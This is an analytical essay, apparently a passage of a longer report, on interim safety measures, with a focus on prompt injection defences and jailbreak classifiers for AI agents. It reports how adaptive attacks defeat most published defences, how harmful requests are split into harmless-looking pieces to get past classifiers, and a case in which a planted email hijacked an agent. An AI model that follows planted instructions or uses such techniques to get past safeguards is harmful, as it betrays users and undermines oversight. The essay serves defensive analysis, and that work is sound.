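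Two other findings in their review suggest that people respond only to changes they notice. In one experiment, people who had driven without a seat belt drove faster once they put one on, but a comparison of separate groups with and without belts showed no such difference. Another researcher argued that hidden protections, such as padded dashboards, do not affect how people drive. If so, random DNS ports probably caused very little false assurance, because few people outside the industry knew about them. A security label on a product's box is more likely to change behaviour.

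Evidence from computer security itself is thin. In *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of paid antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. He corrected for the possibility that people bought the software after an incident, or noticed more incidents because they had it. The difference shrank by about seven percentage points for each year of use. But the survey depends on people remembering and recognising incidents, and corrections like his are never complete.

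*Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?* (2018) used records of people's computer activity rather than self-reports. It estimated that when users doubled their time on piracy sites, the number of malware files on their machines rose by 20%. Users who visited these sites were less likely to have antivirus software, the opposite of what we would expect if the software simply gave people false assurance. This doesn't rule out risk compensation. Careless people may both skip the software and visit dangerous sites, while a careful person who installs it may still become somewhat less careful.

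Whether face masks appear to cause risk compensation can depend heavily on how it is studied. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against it. People kept less distance from someone wearing a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in five of six field experiments. One laboratory study suggested that people were moving away from those without masks, not towards those with them, so even a clear difference in distance may not be evidence of false assurance.

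Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, did find the effect on a large scale. Using location data from phones, they estimated that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. They could not determine whether this increased transmission. For someone who had been spending four hours a day away from home, 24 more minutes is a 10% increase. Restaurants are riskier than many other places, but the increase is still far below the 150% needed to cancel a protection with an *e* of 60%.

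The direct evidence thus gives little support to the fear that false assurance routinely cancels the benefit of a moderately good protection. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* likewise cites HIV prevention trials in which risk compensation was absent or very small. Even in its worst case, the share of infections that a vaccine would avert falls only from 23% to 18%. However, *Modeling HIV Vaccines in Brazil* finds that riskier behaviour could cancel the benefit of a partially effective vaccine. When a protection is very weak, a much smaller increase in exposure is enough to do this. A stopgap with an *e* of 10% does net harm if exposure grows by just over 11%.

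The rule also leaves out the value of extra exposure, since people usually take the added risk to do something they want to do. In *Give PrEP a chance*, Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue that fears about risk compensation in HIV prevention are closely linked to moral judgements about sex, and they want researchers to focus on people's needs instead.

### The economic case against weak measures

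One can argue against stopgaps even if they don't make users reckless, because a weak measure uses some of the limited engineers, money and public attention available. Renaud and Warkentin describe an argument from sports-injury research that measures adopted because "something must be done" can create inertia and discourage the search for better ones. *D* represents this effect in the rule.

The maker of a product gains from releasing it and often bears only part of the harm from an attack. Its own staff estimate *e*, *r* and *D*, so these incentives can bias the estimates, and small errors can easily change the result. In the first example with the 45% tail, the gain from release is 0.87 months of unprotected harm, but if the stopgap removes 55% of the harm instead of 60%, release does net harm.

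This argument is hard to test because nobody can see what successor a company would have built without the stopgap. Ferguson's refusal to spend months strengthening Michael is also some evidence against it. The risk of delay is greater when a company has no plan or budget for a successor, because nothing is then scheduled to replace the stopgap.

### The case for early release

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing imperfect measures early and improving them through use. He was writing about if-then commitments, in which an AI company promises to have certain protections in place if its models reach a dangerous capability. These commitments are policies rather than technical protections, but they resemble openly acknowledged stopgaps. Google DeepMind called its policy "exploratory", OpenAI labelled its own "Beta", and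 Anthropic described its policy as an early iteration.

The successor would be something like the nuclear industry's risk assessments, which quantify the risk of specific kinds of accident. Karnofsky thought that reaching this standard for AI could take decades. To estimate the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, researchers would need to know which steps it makes easier, for whom and by how much. They have no past incidents to count, and the AI systems that worry them most do not exist yet, so they may not have good evidence until those systems are built.

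He therefore rejected proposals to delay either AI development or regulation until risk management is mature. He thought both kinds of delay became less appealing and less realistic once people recognised how long that might take. In his view, critics of vague company policies were comparing them with rigorous policies that nobody could yet write, when the more likely alternative was almost no risk management.

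The most important part of his argument is that early use could make the successor arrive sooner, because companies would collect the evidence that a rigorous approach needs. This would make *D* negative in the rule. If the first example's stopgap brings the successor forward by six months, the gain rises from 12.48 to 15.06. Even the stopgap that increased monthly harm by 5% would produce a net gain if it brought the successor forward by more than 1.2 months.

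Revisions can also raise *e*. Suppose a protection removes only 10% of the harm at first but improves steadily to 70% over 24 months, while exposure is 20% higher throughout. It does net harm at the start but produces a gain of 6.72 over the whole period. Waiting would have been better only if its makers could have learned the same lessons without releasing it.

Karnofsky recognised that governments cannot iterate as easily as companies. Each change to a law can start a new political fight, and an agency given powers may be hard to disband. He suggested laws that require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. He also proposed that critics judge companies by how often they revised their policies and whether they resolved the open questions they listed. He acknowledged that companies had published few updates by December 2024.

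He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led a rewrite of its policy, which appeared in February 2026. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives an insider's account of what early release had achieved.

He believed the original policy had made Anthropic's models more resistant, in certain dangerous areas, to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. A public goal helped get the many departments needed for this work to cooperate, but he was unsure whether the result justified the effort. The policy had less effect on more ambitious goals, such as protecting models from theft by governments, because staff saw no realistic way to meet them.

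Karnofsky had expected the first version of Anthropic's policy to change a great deal, but people treated it as a "sacred cow". He would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known this would happen. The policy also appeared to require a pause in development if Anthropic found certain dangerous capabilities before it had strong enough protections. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models did not have them, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. This weakens the claim that early release speeds up learning, because a policy can distort the evidence it was meant to collect when a finding would have serious consequences for the people who make it.

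The new version dropped the implied promise to pause. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, an online forum, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said readers had expected the protections to be adjusted, not for the if-then commitments to be removed, and that some people had made career decisions based on the original promise. Karnofsky replied that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically. He said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had relied on it.

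As with WPA, different audiences had heard different things. The case for early release depends on everyone knowing what the makers may later change.

There is better evidence that early policies gave others something to build on. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and say these frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. They first reacted negatively to the new version but came to see it more favourably, partly because Anthropic now promised regular reports on its models' risks. They still worried that competitors would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

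The successor to Ferguson's stopgap had an agreed design that outsiders could compare with TKIP. But a company that writes its own safety policy also writes the next version, so it can lower its target as well as find better ways to reach it. How often a company revises its policy is therefore a poor measure of progress unless someone also checks whether the changes strengthen or weaken it.

### Two baselines

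The rule is to compare a stopgap with leaving people unprotected. That was the right comparison for Wi-Fi, because many existing devices would have stayed in use with or without TKIP.

Comparing harm with and without the safeguard is wrong if a company would not release the product without it. The alternative is then no product and no harm from it. In the first example, the safeguard's makers can no longer credit it with removing 12.48 months of unprotected harm, and must instead count the remaining 11.52 months as harm caused by their decision. Release may still be worthwhile, but only if the product's benefits outweigh that harm.

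Often nobody knows what the company would have done. Let *p* be the probability that it would have released the product anyway. Expected harm without the safeguard is then *p* times the unprotected level, so with no delay and no tail, the safeguard reduces expected harm only if:

*p* > (1 + *r*)(1 − *e*)

In the first example, *p* must be above 48%. A safeguard that removes 60% of the harm can therefore increase total harm if it makes an otherwise unlikely release certain.

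A developer holding back a risky AI model faces the same choice if a competitor soon offers one that is just as dangerous. The developer could argue that its own release would add little risk. Williams and Freund distinguish this marginal risk, the amount one company adds, from the overall risk. Anthropic's earlier policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker protections if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that using such a clause would give the company an incentive to understate its marginal risk.

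The claim that people are exposed anyway becomes more plausible over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers will release their models without safeguards, and the paper concludes that society also has to prepare for harmful uses that safeguards fail to prevent.

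This supports the first baseline for capabilities that are already widespread. It gives less support to the first company to reach a new capability, since others may be months or years behind, leaving users without an equivalent until then. If several companies each justify a release by pointing to the others, each can call its contribution to the risk small, even though together they create all of it. A developer relying on the first baseline should therefore name the products that already create the exposure and show that they are comparable to its own.

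### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The rule uses average harm per month, which suits frequent and recoverable losses such as stolen passwords. It can lead to the wrong choice when a single event could cause most of the damage.

Suppose an unprotected system causes 100 small incidents a month, each doing one unit of harm. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a catastrophe that does a million units of harm. Each risk therefore averages 100 units a month. A stopgap prevents all the small incidents but not the catastrophe, and false assurance increases use by 20%. Average harm falls from 200 units to 120, so release is justified under the rule. But the catastrophe is now 20% more likely, and the company's records will probably show no incidents until it happens. Text-message codes had a milder version of this weakness against targeted attacks.

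Early release is also justified only if people can survive its mistakes and correct them. A company can change a filter after a few bad outputs, but what it learns from an irreversible disaster comes too late to prevent it. Some releases are themselves irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it cannot recall every copy and install a better protection. Bernardi and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can often remove the model's safeguards cheaply.

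For such risks, the probability over the whole period is more informative than an average. Suppose an unprotected system has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each month. Over 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is about 11.3%, or about 5.6% with the stopgap from the first example. If the system would be in use without the stopgap anyway, withholding it would double the risk. But if the system is released only because the stopgap exists, the stopgap raises the risk from zero to 5.6%.

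In the second situation, the people responsible could set a limit on the risk of a catastrophic attack before deciding whether to release the safeguard. If the limit were 1% over the 24 months and use rose by 20%, the safeguard would have to remove at least 93% of the risk. Before release, they would have to show that it does, with evidence about catastrophic attacks, because good results against small incidents are weak evidence that it would prevent a catastrophic one.

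## Are current defences against prompt injection a stopgap?

Companies that offer AI agents already ship defences against prompt injection that they expect some attackers to get past. The designers of TKIP, a stopgap for Wi-Fi, knew that an AES-based protocol would replace it. Agent developers have some candidates for a replacement, but each makes agents less useful.

### One channel for data and commands

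A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or web pages as one series of tokens, or short chunks of text. As David C pointed out, the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection, because the model has no boundary between commands and data.

In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) asked AI companies for an interface that takes instructions and untrusted text separately. Most now offer a system prompt, a field for the developer's own instructions. In a 2024 update, Willison noted that system prompts had not proved fully reliable, because instructions elsewhere in the text can still take effect.

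Telephone companies once had the same problem. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier recalls that in the 1960s anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network sent its commands along the same path as callers' voices. AT&T sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. Each change stopped some tricks, but the company could not stop them all until it redesigned its switches. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel.

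AT&T could separate control signals from voice because a phone switch can route a call without processing the conversation. Schneier points out that a language model is useful because what it reads changes what it does. If a user asks an assistant to handle the requests in a colleague's email, the assistant has to act on text that someone else wrote. He still expects a researcher to find a way to separate data from instructions in language models someday.

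David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with higher privileges into using them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets text to the model can use any tool the model can, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. If they don't, he fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

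### What developers deploy

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its web browser agent. OpenAI trained another language model to attack the agent. The attacking model drafts a planted text, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises its draft several times. The attacking model can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. In one attack found this way, an email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks.

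Google offers a classifier safeguard called Model Armor. Such filters also block harmless material. Willison compares them with early web forums that removed all HTML to stop attacks, which made it impossible to discuss HTML. A filter might similarly stop a model from translating an article about prompt injection.

OpenAI's browser agent asks the user to confirm certain consequential actions, such as buying something or sending an email. This lets the user stop an action prompted by planted text, but only if they read the request. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without thinking.

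One defence is to limit an agent's tools, since it cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. For example, OpenAI advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of websites unless a task needs the login. Such limits work even when an injection fools the model, but they also rule out many of the tasks people want an agent for.

Developers acknowledge that these defences have limits. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports Anthropic's view that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote of their strongest design that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved."

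The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot a scam but fixing prompt injection is OpenAI's job.

### The test results of 2026

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the February results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026) quoted the July results for Opus 5 and its rivals in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The September figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

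| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on the first attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark of indirect attacks | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
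| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks | 0.21% on average |

Attacks on Opus 4.6 always failed in one of the two environments and usually succeeded in the other, so a single figure per model means little. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap, with few attacks working when typed directly into a chat and more succeeding when they arrived through tools and outside content.

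Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than one might expect from the success rate of a single attempt. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 30 tries, yet 21.4% of the attacks were still failing after 200. Some situations are apparently much harder to exploit than others, so an attacker stuck on one task may do better to look for another.

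Attackers can also reach many agents at once. If a million agents read the same poisoned web page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 2,000 will.

Defences against prompt injection have improved a lot. OpenAI reported that resistance to indirect attacks on its internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in failures. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

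However, both companies were involved in their own tests. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra as well as to evaluate it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark for Opus 5 with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. The benchmark covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. A determined attacker would instead keep trying attacks on one model until one succeeded.

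The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws its headline from another result, in which no attack on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic making a stronger claim, that the model combined with two added layers of protection brings the success rate down to "~0". His claim is about the whole product, and outsiders would need to attack that product themselves before relying on the claim.

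### Attackers who adapt

Fixed tests can badly overstate how well a defence works. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

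The researchers' automated attacks repeat a cycle of trying variations, scoring the results and improving on the best. A fixed test runs each attack once, whether or not it suits the defence being tested. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
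| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier checks the text | Above 90% |
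| PIGuard | Classifier checks the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Sets the model a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The researchers tested RPO and Circuit Breakers on jailbreaks, the attacks by users that these two defences were built to stop. They tested the other ten defences on prompt injection. In earlier tests with fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. In a selected set of cases that both human contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

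The researchers gave themselves advantages that a criminal might lack. They assumed ample computing power, and when they attacked the classifiers they could see each one's confidence score for whether the text was malicious. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure the resources needed to break it. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

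The results may not hold for the models of 2026. MetaSecAlign and the other trained defences learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack they used. OpenAI's method is closer to that kind of training, so its gains may last longer than those of the older defences. Only tests by outside attackers who adapt to Astra can show how far those gains extend.

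### CaMeL, step by step

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what can happen next. In 2023 Willison proposed a design that uses two language models, one that plans and one that reads. Google DeepMind and the Swiss university ETH Zurich extended it in 2025 in CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system using the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

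1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python: find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document, send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, it passes that text to the reading model, which cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter stores the answer and attaches tags to it, called capabilities. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record where the information came from and who may read it. The planning model never sees the answer itself.
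4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with security policies. It might send an email to a known address but ask the user about an unknown one.

Willison's original design only separated the models, which stops planted text from adding steps to the plan. But an attacker who can edit the meeting notes could still replace Bob's address with another, and the agent would carry out the plan with the wrong recipient. The tags let the interpreter detect that the address came from an untrusted file.

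CaMeL guarantees that planted text cannot make the agent take an action or release data that the policies forbid, but only if the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right. Planted text can still make the reading model produce a false summary, because the tags don't show whether information is true.

CaMeL also cannot help when the user lets a document decide what the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses a test in which the user asks the agent to make a payment that a file specifies. An attacker who edits the file can change the payment, and CaMeL's designers excluded this case from the attacks they aim to prevent. Several independent designs fail this test, which suggests a limit to the whole approach.

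CaMeL's policies matter as much as its separation. In reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but some attacks succeeded with them off. In one task, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file, which defeated the separation.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that uses both fixed attacks and new ones it generates, supports the security claim. On each of the five models tested, fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With no defence, about half of the fixed attacks on one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded.

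Researchers disagree about how many tasks an agent fails to complete because of CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, the completion rate collapsed once the policies were on. Both judgements come from interested parties, since the first paper builds on CaMeL and the second offers a rival system. The loss also depends on the policies, because a strict one blocks legitimate actions as well as attacks. An office assistant would lose little if it emailed the same ten colleagues, but would often have to stop and ask the user if it dealt with strangers all day.

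CaMeL also costs more to run. In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself. He also worries about "user fatigue", the habit of approving every request, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a program will send information, and suggests creating a simpler language for the purpose.

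Even so, Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not just add more AI. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that it seemed an important advance.

### The Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

Other designs give up more flexibility in exchange for simplicity. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that within one session an agent should have no more than two of three properties:

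- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An attacker who wants to steal a user's emails needs an agent with all three properties, because the agent must read the planted text, have access to the emails and be able to send them out. Removing any one property stops the attack. An email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send nothing without the user's approval. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work on its own and needs at least supervision, such as a person's approval.

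The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL because a developer can check a design against it without writing a policy for each piece of data. It is also cruder, because it treats all private files alike and does nothing about planted text that only makes an answer wrong. Meta acknowledges that users may approve bad actions without thinking, and that some of the uses people most want, such as agents that run unattended, will be hard to fit within the rule.

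OpenAI has applied a similar idea in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode switches off live web access, Agent Mode and file downloads, among other features. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages, so a planted instruction cannot leak private data by making ChatGPT visit an attacker's site. In Meta's terms, the setting removes most of the third property.

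OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is for executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it. But its advice to businesses has moved towards limiting what agents can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must check whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Microsoft has developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, tracks where information comes from and enforces rules on where it may go.

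All these designs make an agent safer by preventing it from carrying out arbitrary tasks, a principle that Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, drew from a paper by 11 researchers from companies and universities. Such designs can replace the stopgaps for an agent with a narrow job, but they would take away a general assistant's selling point, which is that it can do almost anything.

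### Do filters mislead their buyers?

Willison argues against filters because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. He also pointed out in 2022 that planted instructions can subvert a filter that is itself built on a language model. But he allowed that a 95% effective defence might be enough for some applications, such as one where an attack only gives the malicious user a strange answer in private.

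Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, is harsher. He runs HackAPrompt, which organises prompt injection contests, and was one of Nasr's co-authors. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculation. A security company attacks a customer's AI system with automated tools, which always find something because every current model has weaknesses. The company then sells the customer a filter that it says will catch almost every attack. Schulhoff argues that the filter fails against attackers who adapt and leaves its buyer overconfident.

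Schulhoff also rejects the argument that filters at least deter attackers, because contestants in his live challenges kept going even when a filter slowed them down. But people who enter a contest to break a filter have already decided to spend time on it. A criminal sending the same planted text to thousands of agents may move on, as most thieves with stolen passwords do when a site asks for a code. Schulhoff also has a financial interest, since he sells courses and private testing. In February 2026 he added a correction to his post, saying that his criticism of CaMeL had misdescribed how it works.

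Nasr and colleagues take a milder view of the same evidence. They found that attacks got through even when several filters worked together, but they still consider filters "useful" against unsophisticated attackers. OpenAI likewise says it aims to keep making attacks harder.

Layering defences makes attacks harder, but by less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their failures were unrelated. But filters trained on similar examples probably miss some of the same attacks, and an attacker can revise a text until it passes both.

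In the Opus 4.6 results, layered safeguards reduced an attacker's success after 200 attempts on the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%, or by about 27%. As a rough estimate from the break-even rule for false assurance, users would lose that benefit if they trusted the safeguards enough to expose themselves to 38% more attacks of this kind. Someone who used to paste in a few selected messages and now lets an agent read all incoming email could easily exceed that.

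No one has measured whether buyers of filters behave this way, so Schulhoff's claim about overconfidence is plausible but untested. His advice on where companies should spend their effort is better supported. He thinks a chatbot that only answers questions needs no filter, because anyone who wants harmful text can get it elsewhere. He sees the danger in agents that both read strangers' text and act on private data, and he wants companies to restrict what those agents are permitted to do.

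### Stopgap or permanent measure?

Trained resistance and classifiers meet the first two of the four conditions for an admitted stopgap, because they are weaker than their makers want and the leading developers say so. Some sellers of filters do not acknowledge this weakness.

The third condition, that nobody can deploy the stronger mechanism yet, holds only for some agents. No one knows how to build a general assistant that reads anything, acts freely and cannot be hijacked. But a company whose agent sorts invoices could restrict it today with an approach like CaMeL or the Rule of Two. If the company relies on a filter instead, it has chosen convenience and should not describe the filter as the best protection currently available.

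The fourth condition fails most clearly, because OpenAI has named no successor that would let it retire the training or the filters. It calls its work on prompt injection a "long-term commitment" and expects to keep finding and blocking new attacks, much as people keep fighting scams. The training and filters are permanent partial measures. They would remain useful even alongside a better design such as CaMeL, which cannot stop planted text from distorting a summary.

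Companies instead describe some of their stricter measures as temporary. Meta's Rule of Two applies "until robustness research allows" agents to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. OpenAI plans to remove its "Elevated Risk" labels from features such as network access for its coding agent once it judges that security has improved enough. These measures are meant to last until people can trust models without them, whereas the Wi-Fi stopgap was a weak protection meant to be replaced by a stronger one.

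Stopgaps usually do harm by staying in use too long, as TKIP did, but a restriction of this kind would do harm if developers lifted it too early. A falling attack success rate puts pressure on developers to lift it, especially when the rate comes from a test they helped design. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has published a threshold that a model must reach before the restriction is lifted, or said who would check that the model had reached it.

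## How have AI developers used interim safeguards on their most capable models?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, although it had not determined that the model required them. These protections are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It called its use of ASL-3 "precautionary and provisional" and continued testing the model.

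OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level. In August 2025 it treated a version of GPT-5 the same way.

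The designers of TKIP, the Wi-Fi stopgap, knew what attackers could do and admitted that their repair was weak, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mainly admitted that they did not know how dangerous their models were. The companies' caution also made the releases possible. Anthropic's policy did not allow it to offer a model above the threshold without ASL-3 protections, so if Opus 4 was above it, Anthropic could not have released the model without them.

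### The classifiers behind ASL-3

The main barrier to misuse in ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Its researchers start with a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to generate a large set of sample requests and answers in many styles and languages, and the researchers train the classifiers on these samples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

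Anthropic published these results in 2025 and January 2026:

| Test | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 computer-generated attacks | No classifiers | 86% succeeded |
| The same kind of attacks | Classifiers | 4.4% succeeded |
| 183 people, more than 3,000 hours | Early prototype | No universal jailbreak |
| Public contest, 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Later version | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
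| Hired testers, about 1,700 hours | Version of January 2026 | One serious weakness |

A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question. Testers looked for one because someone trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that works only once is of little use.

By Willison's standard for partial defences, 4.4% is a poor result. An attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. But these attackers need an account, and each failed attempt leaves a record that can lead Anthropic to close that account. TKIP's one-minute shutdown similarly limited an attacker's guesses. Closing accounts is less effective against someone who has many, and it can't stop someone who steals the model. ASL-3 therefore includes more than 100 security controls, such as a limit on how fast data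 can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Weights are large files, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft.

The early prototype resisted attack partly by refusing too many harmless requests. The later version solved most of that problem but needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. In the January 2026 version, a small check on the model's internal activity screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic estimated that this takes about 1% more computing power. It also made the larger classifier read questions and answers together, because attackers had been splitting harmful requests into harmless-looking pieces. Reducing the computing power needed matters for the same reason it did in Wi-Fi, where Ferguson feared that owners would switch off a slow protection. An AI company pays to run its own classifiers,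 so it has a similar reason to drop expensive ones.

Outside testing also found that safeguards were improving but still breakable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It found such jailbreaks in every system it tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that harmful answers had become harder to obtain, but that users could still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. It also reported that prompt injection attacks succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts.

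Seven hours would discourage a casual user but would not stop a determined group with the necessary skills, and that group might share what it found. These safeguards therefore reduce the number of people who can misuse a model more than they reduce the danger from the most skilled people.

Neither company promised a mechanism to replace its classifiers. Anthropic did promise to keep testing whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But by February 2026, it said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high either. By then Anthropic had also released later models under ASL-3, and the provisional measure had become the normal way to release a Claude model, though the classifiers had improved.

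### OpenAI's measures after July 2026

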